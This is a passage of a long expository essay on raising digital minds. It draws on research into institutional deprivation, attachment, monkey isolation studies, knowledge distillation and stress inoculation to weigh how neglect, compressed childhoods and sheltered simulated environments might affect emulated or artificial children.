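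Many of the adoptees had severe delays when they arrived, but by adulthood most had IQs in the normal range despite their smaller brains. The scanned group still averaged about 11 IQ points below the British adoptees, and brain volume statistically accounted for about half of that gap. One region in the right temporal lobe was larger than expected, and people with a larger region had fewer ADHD symptoms, so some of the brain differences may reflect adaptation rather than damage.

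Social and attention problems were more persistent. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) followed 26 adoptees who had shown marked autistic features as children. They call this quasi-autism because it seemed to come from deprivation and often went with unusual friendliness towards strangers. All 26 had spent more than six months in institutions. As young adults, 59 percent were out of work, education and training, compared with 26 percent of those with similar stays but no quasi-autism and 11 percent of those with short stays or none. Yet the quasi-autism group's satisfaction with life did not differ clearly from that of the other adoptees.

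Later help may have made some difference. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) examined which adoptees improved between the age of 11 and their early twenties. Those who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by 11 improved more in autistic symptoms, ADHD, indiscriminate sociability and IQ, but they did not have better mental health as adults. Bullying, stressful events and the adoptive mother's distress did not predict any of these changes after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

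This help was not randomly assigned, and children with the worst symptoms were more likely to receive it. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average even without treatment, which could explain the link between help and improvement. The link also appeared among the 80 children with the most autistic symptoms at 11, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Adoption in Britain seems to have helped children's IQ more than foster care in Bucharest. But the adoptees had left their institutions about ten months earlier on average, and most stayed in well-resourced homes, while over half of the Bucharest foster placements had ended by late adolescence. The studies also used different tests and comparison groups, so the difference in IQ can't be attributed to any one of these factors. Their findings on attention were more similar, with many children still having problems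 even in good families.

### The evidence beyond Romania

Evidence from around the world is similar to these results from Romania. van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2020), in *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1*, reviewed research on institutional care for *The Lancet Psychiatry*. The meta-analyses drew on more than 300 studies from over 60 countries, according to *Intercountry Adoption is a Child Protection Measure*. Children in institutions did much worse than other children in growth, thinking and attention, and somewhat worse in social and emotional development. After they moved to families, their growth and thinking recovered substantially, but their attention did not.

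Most of these studies can't establish cause, because institutions hold a disproportionate number of disabled children and families may adopt the healthiest first. The main evidence that institutional care causes harm is that the observational studies agree with the Bucharest trial and that longer stays went with worse outcomes. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues could not separate the effect of a stay's length from the effect of the child's age at the time. So we don't know whether many short gaps in care would harm a digital child as much as one long gap in infancy.

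*Structural neglect of children living in institutional settings* (van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2020) describes institutions as harmful "despite all good intentions". A kind nurse caring for a dozen babies still can't respond to most of them promptly, and goes home at the end of the shift.

### Hunger, stimulation and one steady carer

An orphanage can deprive a child in several ways at once. *Electroencephalogram activity related to psychopathological and neuropsychological symptoms in institutionalised minors* follows the psychologist Megan Gunnar in distinguishing unmet basic needs such as food and health care, too little stimulation, and the lack of stable relationships with particular adults. The distinction matters for digital minds because software could easily keep a simulated child well fed and show it a new picture every minute, yet leave it without a carer.

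Hunger does not seem to explain most of the harm. Weight at adoption did not account for the adoptees' smaller brains, although weight is only a rough guide to diet and the researchers had no direct record of what the children ate. In Bucharest, gains in height and weight did not account for the gains in IQ. A healthy body also does not show that the mind has recovered. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* concludes that children can catch up completely in height without recovering in other respects.

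The best evidence on stimulation comes from British residential nurseries of the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Barbara Tizard and her colleagues studied 65 children who had entered one before four months of age. The nurseries had plenty of staff, toys and books, and adults talked and read to the children. But managers discouraged staff from forming close bonds with the children, and staff turnover was high. By age four and a half, the average child had been looked after by about 50 people for at least a week each.

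The children's intelligence was about average at that age, so good food and varied stimulation from changing staff appear to have been enough for normal scores. But of the 26 still in the nurseries, only eight had become attached to a particular member of staff. Another eight were withdrawn, and ten sought attention indiscriminately. Most of those who moved to adoptive families grew close to their new parents, but at 16 they still had more trouble with other teenagers than comparison children did and were less likely to have a special friend.

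Tizard's result complicates the findings from Bucharest, where secure attachment seemed to explain most of the gain in IQ. A likely reason is that a Bucharest foster mother provided both a secure relationship and most of the child's conversation and play, so children who had one usually had the other. In the British nurseries, a frequently changing staff provided conversation without a secure relationship. A digital child could therefore score normally on intelligence tests and still have learned to treat all adults as interchangeable.

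A project in Russia shows how much an institution can achieve by changing how it assigns carers to children. The St Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team worked in baby homes that already provided adequate food, medical care and toys. In one home, the team trained the staff, cut group size from about twelve children to six, gave each group two main carers and stopped moving children between wards. In 2008, the team reported that the average developmental score of children without disabilities in this home had risen from about 57 to 92, where 100 is typical. Scores improved less in a home that received only the training. The team compared whole homes rather than randomly assigning children, but better food is unlikely to explain such a difference.

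Communal sleeping on some Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, provides a much milder test. Infants there spent their days with regular carers and their evenings with their parents, then slept in a children's house. Members took turns watching over them at night, often by intercom, so a crying baby might wait some time and then see an unfamiliar face. In 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared 23 such infants with 25 who had similar daytime care but slept at home. They briefly separated each infant from its mother and watched how it behaved when she returned. By this measure, 48 percent of those who slept communally were securely attached, compared with 80 percent of those who slept at home.

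The sample was small, and kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping may have differed in other ways. Insecure attachment is also common among ordinary children and is not a disorder. Still, the result suggests that good care by day may not fully make up for slow and unfamiliar care at night. The result is also relevant to the plan to give a digital child a rota of trainers in different time zones. Three trainers who stayed for years would be much closer to ordinary family care than the 50 in Tizard's nurseries, if the child knew all three and each answered promptly.

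### Monkeys without any company

A failed simulation could isolate a digital mind more completely than any orphanage isolates a child. The closest evidence comes from isolation experiments that Harlow and his colleagues reported in 1965. They kept newborn rhesus monkeys alone in closed chambers for three, six or twelve months, with food, water and light but no contact with any other animal.

The monkeys that spent three months alone were in severe shock when they came out. One refused to eat and died, but the survivors soon learned to play normally. Monkeys isolated for six months hardly played with normally raised ones. Those isolated for twelve months scarcely played at all, and the researchers stopped the sessions because the normally raised monkeys were injuring them. Rhesus monkeys mature roughly four times as fast as humans, so six months of a monkey's infancy correspond to about two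 years of a child's.

Even so, the isolated monkeys eventually solved laboratory puzzles about as well as other monkeys. Isolation had harmed their social ability far more than this kind of learning. The children in Tizard's nurseries showed a similar pattern, though their conditions were much less extreme.

The damage was also more reversible than Harlow first thought. In 1972, he and Stephen Suomi introduced monkeys that had been alone for six months to normal females about three months younger. The younger monkeys clung to the isolated ones instead of attacking, and within about half a year most of the abnormal behaviour had gone. Nelson and colleagues also report that younger companions seemed to reverse many of the effects of early separation. An owner might try this by giving a neglected digital child younger companions, but those companions would also be children who need care.

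Total isolation removes parents, playmates, touch and nearly everything to look at, so it can't show which loss did the harm. Nelson and colleagues describe other experiments in which researchers removed only the mother and left the infant monkey in its social group. The infants were one week, one month or three months old when they lost their mothers. They still behaved abnormally, and those who lost their mothers earliest were the most disturbed. Many of the abnormalities lasted into adulthood.

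### What an emulated infant would share with a human one

An effect of neglect can carry over to a digital mind only if that mind has the mechanisms the neglect acts on. A faithful emulation of an infant's brain would have nearly all of them, including the tendency to become attached to particular people, the stress response that a carer normally calms, and the circuits that depend on early stimulation. Neglect should therefore affect the emulation much as it affects a human infant.

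The Romanian institutions would be a poor model for most emulated childhoods, because no simulated body would need to go hungry. Tizard's nurseries are a better model. They suggest that an emulated infant with good simulated food, lively surroundings and constantly changing carers might well develop normal intelligence but would often have trouble forming close relationships. They are only a rough guide, since eight of the 26 children there did become attached to someone.

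Some of what a carer provides is physical and easy to overlook. Nelson and colleagues describe experiments by Myron Hofer, who separated rat pups from their mothers and restored the milk, warmth, smell and movement one at a time. Each regulated a different part of the pup's physiology. Hofer called these hidden regulators because nobody could identify them just by watching a mother with her pups. Humans may have equivalents. A simulated carer with a convincing face and voice but no warmth or smell might therefore leave an emulated infant partly deprived, even if the carer answered every cry immediately.

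Designers could also leave out the simulated stress hormones. This might prevent some of the bodily effects of neglect, but it might only stop the infant from showing that something was wrong. Nobody knows whether a human brain without these hormones would form normal attachments.

High speed makes a gap in care more dangerous. Suppose an emulated infant runs at *s* = 100 and its only carer is a program that fails at 6 pm on Friday. If nobody notices until 6 am on Monday, the infant will have been alone for 60 × 100 = 6,000 subjective hours, or about eight months. This exceeds the six-month threshold in the adoption study, and the isolation is more complete than in an orphanage. A simple safeguard would be to halt the simulation whenever the carer stops responding.

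Software could also solve the staffing problem that makes orphanages harmful. If a good digital carer existed, an operator could give each of fifty infants its own copy, which would never have to leave at the end of a shift. Each infant should experience its copy as one steady person, as long as the copy's memories of the child stayed intact. If the operator restored the carer from an old checkpoint, the child would run to someone who looked and sounded familiar but no longer knew the child. The nearest human parallel may be a parent with sudden, severe memory loss, but it is not close enough to predict the effect.

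### Children who lose a carer they already have

An uploaded child would still carry the effects of its life before the upload. If British parents had adopted a child from a Romanian institution at two and uploaded it at six, the attention and social problems would presumably survive the scan, along with whatever the child had gained from its new family.

The findings about deprivation from birth apply less directly to a child who had good care before the upload. A six-year-old with loving parents has already formed attachments, learned a language and discovered that adults can help. If its parents stay behind or run at a different speed, it loses people it knows, whereas the Romanian infants often had no one to lose. Comparing stable with disrupted foster placements in Bucharest is a better guide for this child than comparing orphanages with families. That comparison suggests that losing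 an established home can still be harmful in later childhood, although it is unclear whether the disruptions caused the children's problems or resulted from them.

The age of the child at upload would probably matter too. In the monkey studies, losing a mother at one week was worse than losing her at three months. But the studies can't show at what age a human child could safely move to a simulation without its parents, because the infant monkeys were all very young and lost their mothers permanently. An uploaded late fetus or newborn would face much the same risks as an emulated infant.

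### Learners that have no need for a parent

An artificial learner need not have an attachment system, and without one it could not develop an attachment disorder in the human sense. A mind with no simulated body could not be stunted or gain weight as the Bucharest foster group did. Neglect also could not alter the body's response to stress unless designers copied the relevant hormones. There is no good basis for predicting the attention problems in a mind with a different architecture, because nobody knows exactly how deprivation causes them.

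Some other effects might depend only on learning. An infant whose cries go unanswered has less chance to learn that its actions have consequences. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* links deprivation in the Bucharest children to poorer learning of associations, and links this poorer learning to depression and social problems. An artificial learner that never received useful responses would also lack the data to learn how its actions affect other people. But later experience might fill this gap in its knowledge more easily than in a human child. The link to depression is less likely to carry over, because it presumably depends on how human emotions work.

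Learning whom to trust also takes repeated dealings with the same person. Suppose a learner asks for help 1,000 times, and each carer responds usefully about half the time. If one carer handles every request, the learner can estimate that carer's reliability with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If fifty carers share the requests equally, the learner has only 20 experiences of each, and the standard error rises to 11 points. The learner would then struggle to tell a fairly reliable carer from a fairly unreliable one, so it could reasonably treat them all alike.

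This could explain part of the indiscriminate friendliness of children in institutions, and it would apply to any mind that learned about people from experience. It can't easily explain why some adoptees remained indiscriminate after years in one family, when they had plenty of evidence that their parents were different from strangers. This suggests that their friendliness was more than a sensible response to an orphanage, perhaps an early habit that had become hard to change. The experiments with blurred pictures showed that artificial networks can also acquire early habits that later training does not remove, but nobody has tested whether this happens with trust.

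A steady carer remembers what a child has done and learned, and the child also forms a bond with that carer. A nurse who starts work on Monday doesn't know which game calmed the baby on Friday or which words it has just learned. An artificial learner's new tutor could receive a complete record of earlier lessons and continue from the same point. If the learner needed a steady teacher only for that knowledge, changing tutors every day might do it no harm, and a variety of tutors might even prepare it better for meeting strangers. But an emulated infant would still see an unfamiliar face, however much the new carer knew about it.

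Designers might still decide to give an artificial learner something like attachment. A young mind that prefers a few trusted people is harder for strangers to mislead, and it can explore more boldly if it has someone to return to when confused. But a preference strong enough to be useful could also make the learner suffer or learn badly when those people disappeared, and its designers would have given it the same need that Tizard's nurseries failed to meet.

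## Whether a childhood can be shortened by leaving experience out

Suppose two digital children both come of age after 66 calendar days. The accelerated child has run at *s* = 100 and lived eighteen subjective years. The compressed child has run at about *s* = 17 and has to be an adult after three.

A childhood compressed into three years would be very crowded. Human children spend roughly 43 percent of childhood asleep, so three years contain about 15,000 waking hours, compared with 90,000 in eighteen years. Children hear up to 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. At 150 words a minute, hearing that many words would take about 11,000 hours, or about three-quarters of the compressed child's waking life.

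### What "incompressible" would mean

Ana, the trainer in Chiang's novella, thinks a childhood can't be shortened by leaving experience out. After years of raising a digient, she concludes that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", so the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create. Her evidence is fictional, but we can still test her claim.

In computer science, the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (2001) compares three strings. A short loop can print a long row of 1s, and a slightly longer program can print 123 over and over. But if a string such as 30547430729732 continues without any pattern, it is incompressible, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain the whole string.

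Taken literally, Ana's claim can't be true of any childhood in which a child learns something. Infants learn that dropped objects fall because dropped objects keep falling. If experience had no patterns, a child could learn nothing about the nineteenth year of life from the first eighteen. A child also eats about 6,575 breakfasts by the age of eighteen, and most of them add very little to what the child knows.

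A better version of the claim uses what the computer scientist Charles Bennett called logical depth. Some results have a short description but take a long calculation to reach. Common sense might be like this, because what a child learns at three affects what it can notice at four. For the calculation to take twenty years, however, three more things would have to be true:

1. Each stage needs a great deal of its own experience, and little of that experience is repetition.
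2. Nobody can give the child the results of experience that someone else has had.
3. The child can't learn more from each experience than a human child does.

The twenty years would also have to be subjective years, since acceleration can shorten the calendar time. Ana accepts this when she tries to interest a company in running a society of digients at "hothouse speeds" until it produces programming geniuses, though she privately doubts it would produce any.

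The third premise looks fairly safe for now. Large language models train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times as many as a child hears. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in nine hours, but it played 44 million games against itself to do so. Both learned quickly in calendar time, but from far more experience than any human gets.

### Using someone else's experience

The second premise is the weakest. A child can learn in an afternoon that boiling water makes it safer to drink, without falling ill first. People pass on many such conclusions through teaching and books.

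Reading about something doesn't always have the same effect as living through it. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people either 3 points for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4 points. Thirty-six percent of those who read the odds chose the gamble, compared with 88 percent of those who learned the odds by repeatedly sampling the two options. One reason is that a small sample can easily miss a rare bad outcome. Experience did not necessarily make people wiser, but a child who learned about risk only from books might behave differently from one who had taken risks.

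Engineers can transfer knowledge between neural networks more directly, through a method called distillation. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger network, the teacher, that has already finished training. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the best-known version in 2015. For each possible answer *i*, the teacher computes a score *zᵢ* and converts it to a probability

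*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T* is a number called the temperature. Suppose that the teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and gives scores of 10 to "2", 4 to "3" and 3 to "7". At *T* = 1, the probabilities are 99.7, 0.2 and 0.1 percent, which tells the student little more than the correct answer. At *T* = 5, they are 65, 19 and 16 percent. The student can now learn from a single picture that this 2 looks somewhat like a 3 and slightly less like a 7.

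Hinton and colleagues tested how much training data this could save in speech recognition. A network trained on all the data classified 58.9 percent of short stretches of sound correctly. Training on 3 percent of the data gave 44.5 percent accuracy with ordinary labels and 57 percent with the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, a student never saw a handwritten 3 during training. Once the researchers had corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

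A learner can skip most of the experience behind a simple skill if a teacher has already had it. This shortens later childhoods but not the first one. An owner who already has one adult can also copy it, which takes fewer resources. Ana recognises that copying works, but says each copy would still have lived a lifetime and would deserve respect for it. Shortening childhood is therefore mainly of interest to an owner who wants new individuals.

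Tongzhou Wang and colleagues went further in 2018 by compressing 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into ten artificial ones. A network trained on those ten did nearly as well as one trained on the full set. But the pictures worked this well only for a network with the starting weights they were made for, and they look mostly like noise to a person. If a compressed childhood were like this, carers couldn't judge it by looking, and designers would have to tailor it to each child. Wang and colleagues also had to simulate training many times to find their ten pictures. Designers who did the same with digital children might put many of them through failed childhoods to produce one good short one.

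### Judgement and attachment

A learner can check at once whether it has read a handwritten digit correctly, but judgement is often harder to practise. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had plenty of practice with good feedback. A simulation could supply such practice quickly by presenting one case after another and skipping to the consequences. If a child lends a toy to a friend who loses it a week later, the simulation could jump to the day the friend confesses.

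The child would then miss the week in between, when many other things happened that might have explained the loss. If consequences always followed immediately, the child would get no practice at waiting or at connecting a result with a much earlier cause. This part of judgement is probably hard to teach in less time, because handling delay is part of what the child has to learn.

Attachment to a particular person depends on a shared history. A carer could stage frights and rescues more often so that the child learned sooner that help would come, but a child who needed rescuing every day might conclude that the world was dangerous. Human infants usually form an attachment within their first year, so the bond may not need many years. A three-year childhood might therefore be long enough for the child to become attached, but too short for the slow process of becoming independent.

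Designers might try to give a digital child an attachment to someone without the shared experience that would normally produce it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues took a language model that preferred owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked when both models had started from the same base model. Some preferences can evidently pass between models without any relevant experience. But a child given an attachment this way would love someone it had never met, and that person would have no memory of their supposed years together.

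### Why human childhood is long

Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until at least fifteen. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020) argues that the extra years give children time to explore. Anyone choosing between a favourite restaurant and an unfamiliar one must either exploit what they know or explore for something better. Exploring is more useful early, when the learner knows least and has the longest time to use what it finds. Children are free to explore because adults feed and protect them.

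In one of Gopnik's experiments, adults and preschoolers chose which blocks to place on a machine. Some blocks earned a reward and others brought a penalty. The penalty depended on two features, so black striped blocks brought one but black spotted and white striped blocks did not. After one bad result, adults typically assumed that a single feature, such as the colour black, had caused it. They avoided every block with that feature, so they never found out that they were wrong. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

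Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better than children in laboratory tasks, so results like this are exceptions. Researchers also dispute whether the youngest children explore most. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites evidence that older children explore more broadly and younger ones tend to repeat themselves. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* accepts that children explore more than adults, but calls the cause of the change unclear.

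Even if Gopnik is right, her theory doesn't require exploration to take eighteen years. She compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method in which a program tries random changes and gradually becomes more selective. In the usual version, the program accepts a change that makes its solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is again called the temperature. Suppose a learner can abandon a poor idea only by taking a step that is worse by 2. At *T* = 0.5, each attempt has a 1.8 percent chance of success. Sixty attempts give a 67 percent chance of escape, but ten attempts, in a childhood one-sixth as long, give only 17 percent. If the designer raises *T* to 2, ten attempts give a 99 percent chance. A shorter childhood could therefore work if the learner were more adventurous, though the learner would also do more foolish things and would still need time to settle down.

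Gopnik mentions that long childhoods could also be a by-product of growing a large brain, or could give children time to learn hunting and foraging. If a long childhood is only a by-product of growth, an artificial learner doesn't need one, but an emulated infant might be unable to avoid it. Gopnik also points out that chickens hatch with narrow but well-developed abilities and mature quickly, which suits a predictable environment. An owner who wanted a worker for one stable job might settle for a digital mind like this, and might regret it if the job changed.

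The developmental psychologist David Bjorklund and a colleague argued in 1992 that immaturity can be useful. Young children overestimate their abilities, for example, which keeps them practising things they are bad at. A limited memory may also help children learn language, because they start with small pieces. Jeffrey Elman found support for this idea in 1993 with a neural network that learned complex sentences only if it began with simple ones or with a restricted memory. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks learned at least as well when trained on the full language from the start.

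Evidence from birds suggests that introducing an experience early can have side effects. Robert Lickliter opened the shells of bobwhite quail eggs so that the embryos saw light before hatching. The chicks began to use visual cues earlier than normal, but they no longer responded normally to the sound of their species' maternal call alone. Packing a ten-year-old's experiences into a child's first year might similarly disturb something that normally develops without them.

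### Children who mature early

Some human children mature faster than others, and hardship may be one cause. According to life history theory, an animal in a dangerous environment gains by reproducing early, because it may die young. *Biological Aging in Childhood and Adolescence Following Experiences of Threat and Deprivation* (Colich, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with a meta-analysis of 54 studies and 116,010 people. It separated threat, such as violence or abuse, from deprivation, such as neglect or institutional rearing.

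Children who had experienced threat reached puberty 0.26 standard deviations earlier. Girls' ages at first menstruation have a standard deviation of a little over a year, so this would be about four months. Threat was also associated with faster cellular ageing, by 0.43 standard deviations, as measured by chemical marks on DNA or by the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Deprivation showed no clear association with either. For cellular ageing, however, only two results covered deprivation, and the studies as a whole showed some sign of publication bias.

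Later findings are mixed. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Early-Life Adversity With Measures of Accelerated Biological Aging Among Children*, followed 997 young people in China. Among those with a low genetic tendency to early puberty, both threat and deprivation were associated with earlier puberty. In contrast, *Childhood trauma is linked to epigenetic age deceleration in young adults* reports slower ageing, measured by marks on DNA, among people who had lived in residential care.

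The evidence on brains is weaker. The stress acceleration hypothesis holds that early adversity speeds up the development of circuits between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. These circuits help to regulate emotion, so a child without reliable carers could calm itself sooner. An early study of children from institutions seemed to support the hypothesis, but *Effects of Early Life Stress on the Developing Basolateral Amygdala-Prefrontal Cortex Circuit* notes that a larger study did not reproduce the pattern. Colich and colleagues found no consistent result across the literature. *Childhood socioeconomic status and the pace of brain development* (Rakesh, Sheridan and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing theories conflict on whether hardship speeds up or delays brain development.

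Following the same people over time has not settled the matter. *Adversity and adolescent brain development* (Michel, Rakesh and colleagues, 2026) analysed repeated brain scans of about 10,000 American and 1,800 European adolescents. Those who had been bullied, felt unsafe in their neighbourhood or lacked warmth from their carers had slightly different brains at the first scan, at age 10 or 14. Adversity explained at most about 3 percent of the variation at that point and, in the full samples, did not predict how fast the brain changed afterwards. Michel and colleagues think most of the effect probably came before adolescence. But a smaller grey matter volume at age 10 could mean that the brain matured early or that it was always smaller, and scans that start at 10 can't show which.

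We can't learn much from any of this about deliberate compression. A girl who reaches puberty four months early has a more adult body but no more experience, and her difficulties may come from the violence rather than from early puberty. *Pubertal timing mediates the association between threat adversity and psychopathology* (Shaul, Whittle and colleagues, 2024) reports that timing statistically accounts for part of the link between threat and mental health problems, but a compressed childhood need not involve any threat.

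Tooley, Bassett and Mackey (2021), in *Environmental influences on the pace of brain development*, suggest that chronic stress speeds up brain maturation, while novel and positive experiences slow it down. They also cite computational models in which rapid development brings earlier independence but worse adult performance. If they are right, designers who filled three years with delightful new experiences would slow an emulated brain's maturation and might leave it even further from adulthood at the end.

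### Pupils who finish school early

The most encouraging evidence comes from gifted pupils who skip school years or take university courses early. Educators call this academic acceleration, but it is a mild form of compression, because the pupils spend less time on part of their upbringing. Many teachers and parents worry that it harms these pupils emotionally.

In *Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being*, Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) followed three groups of Americans, 1,636 people in all, who had scored in the top 1 percent on ability tests before the age of 13. They measured acceleration as the number of advanced-placement courses, plus the number of college courses, plus four times the number of grades skipped. At age 50, the participants answered questions about their life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings,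 sense of purpose and view of themselves. The correlation between acceleration and overall well-being was −0.06, so acceleration accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. The participants' average well-being was higher than in national samples.

A second study, of 478 graduate students at leading science and engineering programmes, had the same result. Noreen (2025), also from Vanderbilt University, sees no evidence in this and earlier research that acceleration harms well-being in the short or long term.

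These pupils weren't accelerated at random. Families and schools tend to accelerate children who seem mature enough to cope, and to stop if it goes badly. Suppose skipping grades lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, but the children who skip them would otherwise have been 0.3 standard deviations happier than their classmates. The two effects would cancel, and a study would find no difference. *Acceleration and well-being at age 50 in the top 1%* reduces this problem by adjusting for ability, family background and motivation at 13, and still finds no harm. But it can't adjust for a kind of readiness that parents noticed but nobody measured. The graduate-student study would also have missed anyone whom acceleration had driven out of education.

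The pupils also gave up very little childhood. Even the most gifted group left high school at an average age of 17.2, and all the pupils had years of ordinary family life. The results are good evidence that able children who are ready can skip material they would learn quickly anyway, but they can't show whether a child could skip fifteen years out of eighteen.

### Rests between lessons

Some of the seemingly empty time in a childhood helps the child learn, because people remember more when they spread out their practice. The best gap between sessions depends on how long they need to remember. In 2008, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught obscure facts to more than 1,300 people, had them study the facts again after a gap, and tested them later. For a test 350 days after the second session, the best gap was about three weeks, or 6 percent of the delay. If the same ratio held for longer periods,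 the best gap for remembering something for ten years would be about seven months. An eighteen-year childhood has room for thirty such gaps, and a three-year childhood has room for five.

These gaps are measured in subjective time, so acceleration leaves them intact. Whether compression could remove them depends on why they help, which psychologists explain in several ways.

| Why a gap may help | What has to happen during it | Could carers shorten it? |
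|---|---|---|
| Cells need time to store a lesson | Chemical changes in the cells | Yes, if the child sleeps while its brain runs fast |
| Recalling a half-forgotten lesson strengthens it | Partial forgetting, helped by other activities | Only partly, because the child needs other things to do |
| The second lesson has a new setting | A change of place, mood or company | Yes, by changing the simulated surroundings |

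Fruit flies provide evidence for the first explanation. They form lasting memories of an odour after ten training sessions separated by fifteen-minute rests, but not after ten without rests. In 2009, Mario Pagani and colleagues increased the activity of one enzyme in flies' neurons, and the flies then needed much shorter rests. Designers might be able to make a similar change to an emulated brain, but nobody knows what else it would affect.

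### Running sleep fast

Leaving out sleep would save the most time. During slow-wave sleep, cells in a rat's hippocampus repeat the patterns of activity from an earlier run through a maze, about twenty times faster. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues disrupted the bursts of activity in which this replay happens, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. Carers who simply cut out sleep would probably damage the child's memory.

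A digital child could sleep at a higher speed instead of skipping sleep. A sleeping child hardly needs the outside world, so the invariance argument applies to it more easily than to a child at play, provided that its simulated body speeds up too. Sleep takes up about 7.8 of a human child's eighteen years. If a digital child lived its waking life at ordinary speed and slept at *s* = 100, its childhood would take 10.3 calendar years without missing anything. Some owners in Chiang's novella do this to make their digients mature sooner.

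The carers couldn't postpone all of an emulated infant's sleep until the end of the week. In 2015, Sabine Seehagen and colleagues showed infants of 6 and 12 months how to take a mitten off a puppet and do other things with the mitten. Only those who napped for at least half an hour within the next four hours remembered the actions later. An emulated infant would probably also need frequent naps, though each could take only seconds of calendar time.

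Many artificial learners store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. Extra replay lets them learn more from the same amount of experience, which a compressed childhood requires, but too much replay of early experience can impair later learning. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues trained a program 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience in a simulated body. The program failed to recover even after it had collected plenty of new experience. In other experiments, periodically resetting part of the network prevented much of this damage, although the program then had to relearn what each reset had erased.

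## Sheltered environments, hardship and robustness

Nothing bad has to happen in a simulated childhood. Its builders can make floors that never bruise a falling child, companions who never lie and puzzles that always have a solution. A digital child could spend eighteen subjective years there, in loving company, and still be badly prepared to live anywhere else.

A mind is robust if it keeps functioning, and recovers from setbacks, under conditions it did not meet in childhood. Being robust is different from being calm. A child who has never been frightened may look calm until its first fright, so carers can learn little about its robustness by watching it in a safe world.

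### What a safe world leaves untrained

A child who has never had an accident has had little practice at judging danger. Its carers could explain that knives cut and ice is slippery, but the experiments on gambles showed that people who only read about a risk often behave differently from people who have experienced it. Similarly, a child who has never met malice may know that some people lie without knowing what a lie sounds like.

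Conservationists have compared sheltered and unsheltered animals in a dangerous place. Feral cats kill greater bilbies, small Australian marsupials, so many bilbies live in fenced reserves. In 2019, Alexandra Ross and colleagues released bilbies from two populations into an area with cats. Those that had already lived for two years among a few cats were more likely to survive than those that had never met one. They may have learned to be careful, but the cats may also have killed the least careful ones during those two years. A harsh childhood could likewise seem to produce robust adults if the children it damaged were no longer there to count, as would happen if an owner discarded every digital child that coped badly.

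Small social failures may also be useful practice. Edward Tronick and Andrew Gianino reported in 1986 that mothers and babies are out of step for most of an ordinary play session but repeatedly get back in step. Babies who had experienced more of these repairs tried harder to get their mothers to respond during the still-face procedure, in which the mother stops reacting to her baby. This is only a correlation, but an automated carer that never misread a baby would give it no such practice.

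### Monkeys that spent an hour a week away from home

The idea that a little stress prepares a child for more is called stress inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter wrote of "steeling" effects, noting for example that children cope better with a hospital stay if they have already had happy stays away from their parents, such as a few nights with grandparents.

The best experimental evidence comes from squirrel monkeys at Stanford University. *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys* (Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues, 2019) compared 62 young monkeys that lived with their mothers in social groups. Their cages were warm and clean, with toys and unlimited food, so even the control group had a fairly sheltered childhood.

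Twenty of the monkeys stayed in their groups throughout. The others left for one hour a week for ten weeks, starting at 17 weeks of age. Ten went with their mothers, and eleven went without them. Another 21 also went without their mothers, after an injection of either the anti-anxiety drug alprazolam or an inactive liquid.

Ten weeks after the last separation, the researchers put each monkey and its mother in an unfamiliar cage for half an hour on five occasions. Monkeys that had been away without injections clung to their mothers less in the later sessions and explored more. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol also rose less after the first session. Monkeys that had received injections mostly did not differ from those that had stayed at home.

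Parker and colleagues counted separation from the group, separation from the mother and the injection as one stress each. Later anxiety was lowest after one or two stresses and higher after none or three. Their published statistics imply that this curve accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in anxiety, which is a substantial effect. But the monkeys with and without injections came from different cohorts, and an injection may be a different kind of stress from a separation as well as an additional one. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* also warns that a single research team carried out all the squirrel monkey studies and used some animals more than once.

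It is also unclear whether the monkeys needed to be distressed to benefit. Those that took their mothers along benefited too, so a new place and new neighbours may have been enough. The alprazolam was meant to test this by reducing the monkeys' anxiety during the separations. But the inactive injections also removed most of the benefit, so the experiment could not isolate the drug's effect.

### People who have had some bad luck

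The best-known human evidence comes from *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (Seery, Holman and Silver, 2010), which surveyed 2,398 American adults and then followed their mental health for two years. Respondents said which of 37 kinds of bad event they had ever experienced, such as an assault, a serious illness or a parent's death. They reported 7.7 events on average, and 194 people reported none.

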